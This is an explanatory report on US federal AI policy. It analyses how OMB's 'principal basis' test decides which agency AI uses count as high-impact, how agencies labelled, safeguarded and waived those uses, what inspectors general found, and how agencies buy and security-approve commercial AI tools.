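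Vought applied the presumption that a use is high-impact only to AI that "serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action". This makes the presumption partly circular, because the dispute is usually over whether the AI is a principal basis. Once an agency accepts that it is, the presumption adds only that the effect is significant. An agency that decides the AI is not a principal basis could argue that the presumption never applied, and that it therefore does not have to give a written explanation.

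OMB had already narrowed the test once under Biden. *What Security Companies Need to Know About the New OMB Guidance* (2024), from the trade group Security Industry Association, explains that OMB added "principal basis" to the definitions only in the final version of M-24-10. OMB also raised the threshold for the presumption from "meaningfully" to "significantly" influencing an outcome.

OMB's instructions for the 2025 inventories still use the older phrase. Agencies can normally leave out AI they use only for research, but they must list it if it helps to "control or significantly influence" a decision about individuals. An agency may therefore have to list a tool because of its influence, even if that influence is too small to require safeguards.

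### One benefits tool under both standards

The hypothetical disability software described earlier could come in two versions. One reads a claimant's records and recommends a denial, which a caseworker can accept or reject. The other only ranks the files for a caseworker to read.

| What happens | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| The software recommends denial and caseworkers routinely accept | Safeguards apply | Safeguards apply |
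| The software recommends denial but caseworkers decide from the full file | OMB presumes that safeguards apply; only the chief AI officer can decide otherwise | A programme official can decide that safeguards do not apply |
| The software only ranks files | OMB presumes that safeguards apply if the ranking significantly influences decisions | Safeguards probably do not apply, unless the order itself has a significant effect |

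Whether the version that recommends denials counts as high-impact under M-25-21 depends on how caseworkers review its recommendations. If they spend a minute on each file and accept 98% of the recommendations, the software is a principal basis for the denials, no matter who signs them. If they read the medical records and write down their own reasons, the agency can reasonably argue that it is not.

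The 98% agreement rate alone would not show whether caseworkers check the tool's recommendations carefully, since careful caseworkers would also agree with a very accurate tool most of the time. The agency could learn more by inserting some recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the caseworkers catch. Vought did not require this kind of test before an official decides that a use is not high-impact.

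The ranking version is harder to classify because it involves two decisions. If caseworkers eventually read every file in full, the ranking has little effect on who is eligible, but it completely determines who waits longest. If the last claimant waits eight months longer than the first, the ranking is the basis for an action that arguably has a significant effect on access to a benefit, so the software is high-impact. If the difference is two days, it is not. An agency that considers only the final ruling on each claim would miss the effect of the delay. Vought noted that AI can create risks when no one has obviously made a decision, as when it performs a task in the background.

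### How agencies labelled their uses

Brookings compared the 2024 and 2025 inventories in April 2026. Agencies flagged 351 uses as rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, or 16.5% of the total. In 2025 they flagged 445 as high-impact, or 12.3%. The share fell because the inventory grew faster than the number of flagged uses.

Brookings matched entries by agency and name to see whether agencies had relabelled existing systems, and found more than 1,000 uses in both years. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 (85%) kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. The downgraded uses included machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices, which resembles the ranking version of the disability software. For more than half of the downgrades, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.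 Eight uses gained the label for the first time, including some in health care billing and diagnosis.

Relabelling accounts for very little of the fall from 16.5% to 12.3%. Among the uses that Brookings could match, agencies removed the label from 24 more than they added it to, or about 0.7% of the 2025 inventory. Most of the fall came from entries that Brookings could not match, many of them new. Agencies labelled about 10% of those as high-impact, compared with up to 18% of the matched ones.

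NASA accounts for part of this. It listed 425 uses in 2025, up from 18, mainly because it began to include research and development, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article on the federal technology news site FedScoop. Without NASA, the high-impact share in 2025 would have been about 14%.

The 85% figure also covers only the 207 uses that the analysts could trace, out of 351 that agencies had flagged in 2024. Agencies may have retired, renamed or stopped reporting the other 144. If all of these were still running, the share that stayed flagged could be anywhere from 50%, if all had lost the label, to 91%, if all had kept it. The comparison is good evidence that agencies kept the label on most of the systems they continued to report under the same name, but it provides little evidence about the rest. Agencies also fill in the inventories themselves,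 and FedScoop reports that some removed high-impact labels around the April 2026 deadline for applying the safeguards.

The 2025 inventory added a label for uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that the agency has judged not to be. Agencies gave it to 110 uses, about one for every four they labelled high-impact. The true number may be higher if some agencies read the presumption strictly and marked such uses as not high-impact.

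The high-impact label is also spread very unevenly across agencies. FedScoop found that the Department of Veterans Affairs had most of the high-impact uses, followed by the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the Energy Department. NASA had one. It initially identified three uses as possibly high-impact but decided after assessment that they did not qualify. NASA says its number is low because most of its AI is still in research, which is plausible.

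The Department of Health and Human Services labeled only two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact and downgraded several systems it had flagged earlier, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. One of its high-impact entries, FedScoop reported separately, is a planned system to verify the identity of adults who apply to sponsor unaccompanied children. Yet Brookings counted 89 health and medical uses in the department's inventory. Veterans Affairs listed 166 high-impact uses. It runs hospitals, so more of its AI would be expected to affect patients directly, but the gap is so wide that the two departments probably also interpret the definition differently.

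### Whether the test is too narrow

Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the inventories, told FedScoop that the principal-basis test was "extremely narrow as a definition". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks the test makes little technical sense. Most high-impact systems combine software with a human process, so it can be very hard to tell how much of a decision rests on the AI. She suspects the wording confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. She says it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

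Friedler's question would be easier to answer, but it would cover far more tools. A program that finds the right regulation or converts a scanned form into text is also part of the process, and Stanford RegLab had objected to putting such tools through the full set of checks. Friedler's approach would work better if less influential tools had lighter safeguards, but M-25-21 has only one set of safeguards.

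Simplicity is a good argument for merging the two overlapping categories in 2025, but not for narrowing the presumption. OMB could have merged them and still presumed that any listed use with significant influence needed safeguards.

A better argument for the narrower test is that if people really check a tool's output, they will catch some of its errors, so testing the tool beforehand prevents less harm and may not be worth the delay. The strength of this argument depends on how well people check.

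Officials at the Small Business Administration, which was piloting a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans, disagreed over whether this use was high-impact. The agency's inspector general concluded in September 2026 that it was, but managers said it was not, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the pilot was missing from the agency's inventory and that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses.

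The inspector general has the stronger case on the subject matter, since fraud detection in government services is on Vought's list. The managers could still be right if investigators build each case independently and a flag has no consequences for the borrower in the meantime. But if a flag freezes a loan or starts an investigation, the flag would seem to be the principal basis for that action. The agency agreed to develop a better process for classifying its uses.

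### Hiring and the August 2026 memorandum

The most detailed official reading of "principal basis" comes from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer, Starr, writes that agencies were "overly cautious" and often assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. Starr blames the caution on incentives, because a personnel officer who tries AI risks being accused of misusing it, while others in the agency benefit from faster hiring. Pahlka made much the same complaint about cautious officials.

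OPM's director set out the new reading on 27 August. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, told agencies that four kinds of use are generally not high-impact:

- drafting job descriptions, announcements, qualification requirements and interview questions
- helping officials evaluate applicants, for example by screening and summarising résumés
- checking a hiring file for missing documents or errors before the final offer
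- analysing completed hiring as a whole, such as how long it takes

Evaluating applicants is the contentious use, since pre-employment screening is on Vought's list. Kupor argues that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result, because the official's own review then justifies the decision. He cites a footnote in M-25-21 under which agencies can use AI within a listed process without the AI being high-impact.

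Kupor also says that a formal sign-off alone does not keep a use from being high-impact. A use is high-impact if officials in practice approve the AI's output without looking at the underlying record, or if an official rejects an applicant and the recorded reason merely restates the AI's. Software can score and rank candidates without being high-impact, but only if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and bases the decision on the full record. When AI is the only scorer and nobody can review how it reached a score, Kupor tells agencies to apply the safeguards.

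These conditions limit how much time an agency can save. Suppose that 400 people apply for a job and each application takes ten minutes to read in full. Reading them all takes about 67 hours. If the official instead spends one minute on an AI summary of each, the job takes less than seven hours, but the summaries become the basis for most of the rejections. The agency therefore saves the most time when it has the weakest claim to an exemption. Kupor does let agencies use sampling and quality checks to establish that the AI is accurate enough to rely on, but he does not specify how large a sample they need.

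His reading also doesn't quite fit the definition. He asks whether the official's judgement, "rather than the AI output", justified the decision, as if only one of them could. But the definition refers to *a* principal basis, so a decision could have two. An official who reads a résumé carefully after seeing that the software ranked it 390th out of 400 may be relying on both the ranking and their own judgement.

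Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the clear instructions but objected to the conclusion on evaluating applicants. He told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026) that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will probably have a large effect on who gets hired, yet the agency may not have to test it or assess its impact. He added that labelling a tool high-impact does not forbid its use, as Kupor also reminds agencies.

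Some protections apply whether or not a use is labeled high-impact. Agencies must check that AI-assisted ranking gives veterans the preference they are due and that applicants with disabilities can use the system. They must also keep records they can audit and follow the existing rules for showing that selection criteria relate to the job. But OPM announced that it had removed references to one older set of standards, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, from its regulations. The Justice Department had concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines unlawfully encouraged race-conscious decisions.

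Kupor's memorandum is advice. OPM consulted OMB on it, but each agency still makes its own determinations, and M-25-21 prevails if the memorandum conflicts with it. Kupor supplied model wording for agencies to adapt, with a blank for describing their own process. The wording commits an agency to reconsider if an audit shows that its officials are not reviewing applications as described.

Independent review takes staff time, which some agencies say they no longer have. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department said staff and budget cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He was discussing IT tools, not hiring or benefits, and he wanted tight limits on what unsupervised software could do. But if personnel offices are as short of staff, their officials may start approving AI output without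 reading it. The use would then become high-impact under Kupor's test, though the agency might not find out unless it audited its reviewers.

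## Safeguards, waivers and the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply seven minimum practices to each high-impact use of AI or end that use. Vought told them to "document implementation" by then and be ready to report to OMB. An agency could meet the deadline with complete documentation even if it had carried out the practices poorly.

### What each safeguard requires

Before deployment, an agency must test the system and write a plan to reduce its risks. If the vendor won't share its code, model or data, staff can query the system and study the answers, or give the vendor test cases and get the results back. The second method is weaker because it shows the vendor the test data, and Young had told agencies to avoid doing that where practicable. Vought encourages but does not require agencies to check that vendors are not training on test data.

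M-25-21 sets no minimum accuracy or sample size, so an agency can comply by running a weak test. Suppose the benefits agency tries its disability software on 1,000 old claims, 20 of them from people with unusual work histories. If the software gets 10% of such claims wrong, it still has about a one in eight chance of making no errors on those 20. The agency could then truthfully record that it had tested the software while knowing little about how it treats that group.

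The second safeguard is a written impact assessment, which must cover:

- what the AI is for, and how its expected benefit compares with the existing process
- which data went into it, and whether they suit the task
- how using it, or not using it, could affect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- when the agency will reassess it
- what it will cost and save
- what concerns an independent reviewer inside the agency raised
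- who accepts the risk, with that person's signature

Stanford RegLab had asked in 2023 for the comparison with the existing process. But Vought lets agencies support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis". An official can therefore satisfy the requirement by writing that the software will improve the customer experience, without making a prediction that someone can check a year later, such as that waiting times should fall from eight months to six.

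Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it through testing and periodic human review "where feasible". It has to look for changes in the system, the data or how staff use it, and for possible violations of privacy or civil rights law. A dashboard that counts logins and processed claims can't reveal wrong decisions. To find those, the benefits agency would need examiners to decide a sample of claims again without the software, which would take some of the staff time the software was supposed to save.

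People who operate the system need periodic training specific to it, and the agency decides how often. An agency that treats this as a formality would give them a general online AI course with a certificate. Operators' ability to spot the system's typical mistakes is a better sign of useful training than a certificate.

The agency must also provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. A person does not have to approve every action. Vought's example is an automatic safety mechanism that must react at once to prevent an injury.

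Oversight can fail even when a person looks at every result. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that officials can't review an AI's output independently, because they have already seen it and it shapes what they do next. One of her examples is a border surveillance tower that detects people and alerts agents. Homeland Security says that because the tower "merely alerts" agents, it is not high-impact. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so they depend on what the system flags.

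The example also shows that reviewers catch false alarms more easily than missed detections. An agent can look at the image and dismiss a false alarm, but nobody reviews the people the system failed to notice. Froude's general claim is still too strong, because an agency can have officials record their own judgement on a sample of cases before they see the AI's output, then compare the two.

People affected by decisions made with AI must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies can extend an existing appeals process, which is sensible for benefits, but the second review may repeat the first mistake if the appeals officer reads the same AI summary as the first examiner. Appeals also help only the people who file them. If software wrongly denied 1,000 claims and 15% of those claimants appealed, even perfect reviewers would correct only 150 errors.

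Finally, the agency must let staff who use the system and members of the public give feedback where appropriate, and it must use what it learns. A proper survey takes more work than an inbox for comments, partly because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires OMB to approve some government surveys in advance. Brookings puts the approval time at six to nine months.

The qualifying phrases have a legitimate purpose, since software that controls a dam, for instance, may make no decisions about individuals that could be appealed. But the phrases also let an agency write "not applicable" for a safeguard that does apply.

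### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

The waiver rules are largely the same as in M-24-10. An agency can still waive a safeguard if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and it must still confirm waivers annually and publish a summary of them. The chief AI officer decides after consulting other relevant officials and cannot delegate the decision. The officer must send OMB the supporting evidence as well as the reasons, and must reconsider the waiver if conditions change significantly. An agency with no waivers must publish a notice saying so.

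If a high-impact use does not comply and has no waiver, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality", but it can keep the rest of the computer system running. Under M-24-10 an agency could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year, but Vought did not include that option.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out "when possible", and the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable. M-25-21 sets no specific limit on a pilot's size or length.

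Agencies have hardly used waivers. By autumn 2025, about 20 agencies had published compliance plans, and all but three described a waiver process, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). None reported approving a waiver. The National Archives told its chief AI officer to grant them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

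By April 2026 the Energy Department was one of the few agencies using a waiver, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Its chief AI officer had waived independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. Yet the department labelled the tool as not high-impact, and tools that are not high-impact don't need a waiver.

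Agencies may have issued few waivers because they were able to apply the safeguards, but they also had easier ways to avoid the safeguards than issuing a waiver. Removing the high-impact label requires a written explanation and a published summary, but no annual renewal or automatic report to OMB. An agency can also move a system back to the pilot stage. The number of waivers is therefore a poor measure of how often agencies do without safeguards, unless someone also counts removed labels and long pilots.

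### What agencies did around the deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The table shows some of their answers and what the agencies put in their updated inventories.

| Agency | What it did | What was missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Reported that it had applied every safeguard and had paused or ended uses that fell short | It listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
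| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | How good the testing and monitoring were |
| NASA | Removed uses that did not comply; said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | It had not finished the monitoring protocols or the independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been a pilot | It gave no information on appeals for the other two |
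| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records management system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact | It did not answer FedScoop's questions |

NASA's own inventory contradicted its answer, which shows why a general assurance is weak evidence. The Energy Department's change may have been justified, because Copilot is a general office assistant and using it to draft emails does not decide anyone's rights. That reasoning would not apply if staff used it to assess claims or applicants.

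The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither posted updates nor answered FedScoop. The lack of an update from Transportation was surprising because its 2025 compliance plan had described a mandatory system for tracking high-impact decisions and waivers, and a committee that advises on safety and rights.

Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, on top of the 43-day shutdown in 2025. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept this as an excuse, because the department had known the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology added that agencies had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024. This is a good point about existing systems, because M-24-10 had required agencies to apply most of these safeguards by December 2024. Replacing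 it gave the slowest agencies more time.

Homeland Security finally updated its inventory in late July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). It had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and filled in the safeguards for most of them. Some of the other changes were harder to explain:

- Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had previously published.
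- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to the pilot stage, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. It also deleted the safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress".
- ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as deployed since June 2025. The previous inventory had described it as not yet deployed.
- The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool to high-impact but marked the appeals requirement as not applicable.

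ICE also retired a tool called Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. The agency gave no public reason, so it is unclear whether the deadline forced the retirement.

The licence plate reader is the clearest problem. It has run for ten months, which is hard to describe as limited in duration, and drivers have no practical way to opt out of having their plates read. For the uses that stayed deployed, Anex-Ries asked what had happened between April and July. Either the department had put the safeguards in place without publishing them, or it should have switched those systems off.

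By the broadest measure, from Brookings, more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some required information about safeguards. This figure is a poor guide to how many agencies missed the deadline, because agencies had to publish those inventories by 28 January 2026, more than two months before the safeguards were due. A use with one blank field also counts the same toward the 85% as a use with every field blank.

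An agency may have safeguards that it hasn't published. A hospital, for example, may have tested a diagnostic tool thoroughly but never copied the results into a spreadsheet. Friedler, who was disappointed that Veterans Affairs had published less detail for 2025 than for 2024, told FedScoop that the department might still be taking the same care, though she had much less confidence that it was. Outsiders can't tell from a blank entry alone whether an agency was careful or negligent, and Brookings notes that some offices are unsure what they are supposed to report.

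Other critics consider the blanks themselves a failure. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that Homeland Security and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. This criticism does not depend on what the agencies did in private, because they have a separate duty to publish the information.

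### What auditors found

Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, can ask for documents that outsiders can't see. At the Agriculture Department (USDA), the blanks did reflect missing work. The department published no compliance plan in autumn 2025. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (May 2026), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General, concluded that USDA had not fully put cybersecurity and governance controls in place for its AI.

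The inspectors found that USDA had missed the April deadline for the minimum practices, MeriTalk reported. It had also failed to update its policies or write one on generative AI by December 2025. The inspectors said this happened because the department had put implementing AI ahead of controls. ExecutiveGov reported that 73 of the 82 uses they identified had no authorisation to operate, the separate security approval for IT systems, which suggests that the problem went well beyond unfinished AI paperwork. USDA OIG accepted the department's plans for addressing all four of the inspectors' recommendations.

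The Veterans Affairs inspector general examined AI chat tools, which some staff use in clinical work. Department leaders had tried to cut "unnecessary levels of bureaucratic oversight", in line with M-25-21. The inspectors found that this emphasis had influenced oversight decisions and left risk management insufficient for a use they considered high-impact, according to FedScoop. They thought a feedback loop and a way to detect patterns could help prevent patient safety events.

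This is some of the most direct evidence that the push for speed has weakened safeguards. The leaders the inspectors interviewed had prioritized rapid access. However, the finding concerns only one kind of tool in one department. Veterans Affairs also filled in every safeguard field for 90 other uses, so an agency can keep good records for some systems while having weak control of others.

The safeguards also have gaps, which could remain even if an agency followed them exactly. A panel of experts told GAO about ten challenges in protecting privacy when agencies use AI. As of January 2026, OMB's guidance addressed two of them, staff skills and expanding AI with privacy protections, but did not fully address the other eight, according to HSToday's *GAO*. GAO wants OMB to identify known privacy risks for agencies and help them share ways to measure and audit privacy, according to Brookings.

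More evidence should come from an audit of the Department of Health and Human Services, which has the most AI uses of any agency and labels very few of them high-impact. The department's inspector general announced the *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (HHS OIG, 2026) on 2 July 2026. The auditors will examine whether the department's AI governance meets both federal requirements and its own.

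### Homeland Security's power to waive its own rules

A revised Homeland Security directive on AI took effect in September 2026. According to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), the directive lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the list of prohibited uses. M-25-21 allows waivers only of the minimum practices and only on its two grounds.

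The department had adopted the prohibitions in the last days of the Biden administration. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* reported in January 2025 that staff could not rely on AI output as the sole basis for law enforcement actions or for denying benefits. They also could not use AI for "unlawful or improper" large-scale surveillance. The 2026 directive keeps the surveillance ban almost unchanged.

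Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that the chief AI officer could waive a prohibition indefinitely, without review by the privacy or civil rights offices and without telling Congress or the public. He told Wilkinson that a rule with a built-in waiver is not a rule. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expects that any competent chief AI officer could put together a justification for a waiver.

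A waiver under the clause must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, so the officer can't authorise illegal surveillance or excuse a high-impact use from OMB's safeguards on grounds other than the two OMB allows. The waiver power matters most where the department's own rules are stricter than the law, as with surveillance that is "improper" but not illegal. People have the least outside protection in those cases, because the department's rule may be the only one that applies.

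Wilkinson does not report that Homeland Security has explained the clause or used it so far. The department could plausibly want an exception for emergencies its lawyers had not foreseen, but a waiver that expired after 90 days and was sent to Congress would also serve that purpose.

ICE did comment on a related contract, a $125 million award in September to Thomson Reuters Special Services that would let the agency monitor a million people and identify possible crime or fraud in advance. A spokesperson said that ICE's use of AI remains subject to governance, documentation and reporting requirements, and that its technology office will check any AI in the contract against the directive. That assurance means less if the chief AI officer can waive the directive. According to the department's 2025 compliance plan, that officer was also its chief information officer, so the person who decided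 on waivers was also in charge of supplying the technology.

### Human review after staff cuts

Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after the cuts. According to Will, Rojas wants AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to do the work and report back to people.

Rojas would allow this only for agents with minimal privileges, at agencies that have analysed their networks, isolated the risky parts and adopted "a really good risk management framework". Continuous monitoring would replace some human checks. This could in principle satisfy M-25-21, which requires suitable oversight but not a person at every step.

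Rojas said his own department, USDA, had the right kind of network protection. But five months earlier, its inspector general had found that most of its AI uses lacked security approval and that the department had not applied the minimum practices. Unless USDA has fixed those problems since, it does not meet his conditions. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, defended human review at the same event. He compared AI to a gun in a child's hands, where the adult remains responsible.

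Staff cuts weaken several safeguards, because independent reviews, appeals and repeat checks of decided claims all need people. An agency without enough staff could use AI for fewer high-impact decisions, or apply for a waiver and explain the shortage publicly. Either would be better than naming a reviewer on the form who no longer has time to read the file.

### Explaining rules drafted with AI

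The Administration for Children and Families also uses two AI tools to identify grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders on diversity programmes, FedScoop reports. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, has suggested using AI to read executive orders, OMB memoranda and other policy documents and check that the government's work matches the president's intentions.

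An agency that drafts regulations with AI may also have trouble complying with the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make rules. The Act normally requires an agency to explain a new regulation and respond to significant public comments, and a court can strike the regulation down if the explanation is inadequate. A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any rule, including reasons that no official considered. If it also summarises thousands of comments, it may leave out an objection that the agency was legally required to answer.

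It is unclear whether the minimum practices would cover this. Vought does not presume that writing regulations is a high-impact use, although regulations have legal effects. Officials who adopted a model's draft with few changes would have trouble denying that the draft was a principal basis for the regulation. If they used the model only to tidy their own wording, no safeguards would apply.

Courts usually judge a rule by the reasons an agency published and seldom examine internal drafts, so using AI would not in itself make a regulation unlawful. The drafts matter more to an inspector general or a later official who wants to know how the agency reached its decision. Federal law already requires agencies to preserve records that document their decisions, under the supervision of the National Archives. On an ordinary reading, that requirement could cover the instructions an official gave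 a model and the draft it produced, if they show how a provision came about. Keeping every routine prompt would make the useful ones hard to find, but an agency that kept only the final text could not show which reasons came from its officials and which from the model.

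## How agencies buy and approve AI products

The safeguards in M-25-21 govern how agencies use AI, much of which they buy from companies. Before a civil servant can use a commercial chatbot at work, the agency needs a contract with the vendor, terms that protect its data, and security approval. Since 2025 the Trump administration has tried to speed up buying and approval, and the General Services Administration (GSA) has negotiated prices close to zero. The administration has also used contracts to influence how the models answer questions.

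### Writing the contract

If the benefits agency wants to buy an assistant that answers staff's questions and summarises documents, it has to follow OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22. The memorandum replaced Biden's M-24-18 on 3 April 2025 and covers contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025, as well as older contracts that they renew after that date.

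The agency first brings together staff who know about purchasing, security, privacy, law and budgets. They list the uses they can foresee and make an initial judgement on whether any would be high-impact. This partly addresses the complaint Langevin reported, that nobody could tell when during a purchase to assess the risks. But a general-purpose assistant is hard to classify in advance, because one employee may use it to tidy emails and another to summarise a disability claim.

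A footnote in M-25-22 describes high-impact AI as "the primary basis" for a decision, while M-25-21 uses the broader phrase "a principal basis". The wording in M-25-21 governs, but a purchasing team that read only the footnote could overlook some high-impact uses.

Before choosing a product, the agency must test the candidates as far as practicable. Its independent tests must use data that the vendor can't see, as under M-24-18. If it lets the vendor run the tests instead, it must ask for results detailed enough to check. The contract must also let the agency keep monitoring the product, for example every quarter.

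Other terms protect the agency's data, such as a claimant's medical history that a caseworker pastes into the assistant. M-25-22 keeps the rule that vendors can't train commercial models on non-public data without the agency's consent. The vendor can keep only the information it reasonably needs to do the work.

To limit lock-in, OMB requires contract terms on issues such as moving data and models to another vendor, transferring knowledge and making prices clear. It suggests that agencies should favour vendors that charge everyone the same published prices and avoid bulk pricing, minimum spending and exclusive discounts.

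M-25-22 also makes it policy to "buy American" and use as much American AI as the law allows. It does not specify how much worse or more expensive an American product may be before an agency should choose a foreign one, or whether a product counts as American if a company in Virginia built it on a Chinese model. GSA's first draft of a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined American systems as those "developed and produced in the United States", which leaves the question about foreign models open.

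Most of these terms take time to negotiate. To save time elsewhere, M-25-22 encourages agencies to specify the result they want instead of the technology. It also told GSA to plan public buying guides by July 2025 and to build a shared collection of contract language and negotiated prices by October. If another department has already agreed on data terms with a vendor, the benefits agency can start from those.

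### Prices close to zero

GSA launched the OneGov programme in April 2025 to negotiate with technology companies on behalf of the whole government. It reached nearly two dozen deals in about nine months, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. The AI deals began in August 2025, when GSA (2025) announced that any agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. MeriTalk reported that the price covered a year and that OpenAI added 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models.

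The government had previously contracted to pay $191 per user a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. A benefits agency with 10,000 staff would pay about $1.9 million a year at that rate. At $1, the agency doesn't have to set aside money in its budget, and the order is far too small to trigger the rules that require agencies to compare competing offers.

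Other companies made similar offers. Anthropic opened its deal to all three branches of government, and xAI charged $0.42 per organisation for its Grok models. Most of these prices were temporary.

| Product | Introductory price | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off usage for 27 months from 1 October 2026 |
| Claude | $1 per user | 40% off usage, announced on 27 October 2026 |
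| Gemini | $0.47 per agency for a year | Same price, extended to 28 February 2027 |

The ChatGPT and Claude discounts apply to tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which companies count to measure usage. Neither deal has a minimum purchase. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes the Claude offers, and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) describes the Gemini offer.

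Laura Stanton, then the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said the first deals let agencies try new technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". That is a good reason for a cheap trial, because an agency that has used three assistants for six months should be able to write a better contract than one that has only seen sales presentations.

When GSA announced the new ChatGPT deal in September 2026, it said OneGov's AI agreements had saved about $1.4 billion. The agreements gave roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools, so the claimed savings come to about $400 per employee. GSA did not say which prices it compared against. If it used list prices, agencies would never have spent much of the $1.4 billion, because few would have bought several chatbots for every employee.

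### Security approval

After signing a contract, the agency needs the usual security authorisation before it can release the assistant to staff. Nearly all commercial chatbots run in the cloud, where agencies rely on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). GSA runs this programme so that many agencies can reuse one security review.

Under the traditional FedRAMP process, a vendor had to find an agency to sponsor it, document how it met hundreds of security requirements, and hire an outside assessor to check its compliance. This often took more than a year. In March 2025 GSA announced a faster route called FedRAMP 20x, which it hoped would take weeks. Vendors using this route do not need a sponsor, and automated checks replace much of the written documentation. That August, GSA gave priority to AI assistants for routine office work.

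Automated checks can improve security as well as speed. A program can confirm every day that a vendor encrypts its data, while a written description may be out of date before anyone reads it. But the program finds only the problems it was designed to look for, so experienced reviewers still have to examine unusual systems.

FedRAMP may not have enough staff. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) targeted the programme early on, according to Dudley (2026) in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*. She also points out a conflict of interest, because the companies under review pay the supposedly independent assessors. An assessor with a reputation for failing products may struggle to find customers.

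The older process had serious faults too. The investigative newsroom ProPublica found that FedRAMP had approved GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government information, despite a "lack of confidence in assessing" its security. Tony Sager, a former National Security Agency computer scientist, called this "security theater". A slow review is therefore not necessarily thorough. Nobody has yet compared how many weaknesses each route misses, so there is no basis for concluding that a faster review is just as good.

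FedRAMP checks only how well a service protects information. A secure assistant can still leave a diagnosis out of a summary, so the benefits agency has to test for such omissions itself.

The agency also has to check which version of a product it is ordering. GSA's ChatGPT discount includes but is not limited to models in FedRAMP-authorised environments, so an agency can't assume that every version of a product offered through OneGov is ready for sensitive data.

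### Release to staff

Each agency must then set up accounts, connect the assistant to its network, and decide which documents staff may put into it. An agency with few specialists can find this harder than paying for the product. USAi, GSA's shared platform for trying generative AI, does some of this work for agencies.

USAi also helps agencies avoid committing to one supplier, because staff can try different models through the same service. It was free for its first year, but Will (2026) reports in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* that agencies now pay a platform fee plus usage costs. GSA did not respond to questions about how much it charges. A small agency that joined because USAi was free may now find it cheaper to buy a single chatbot directly, but it would then lose the chance to compare models.

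### The order on "woke AI"

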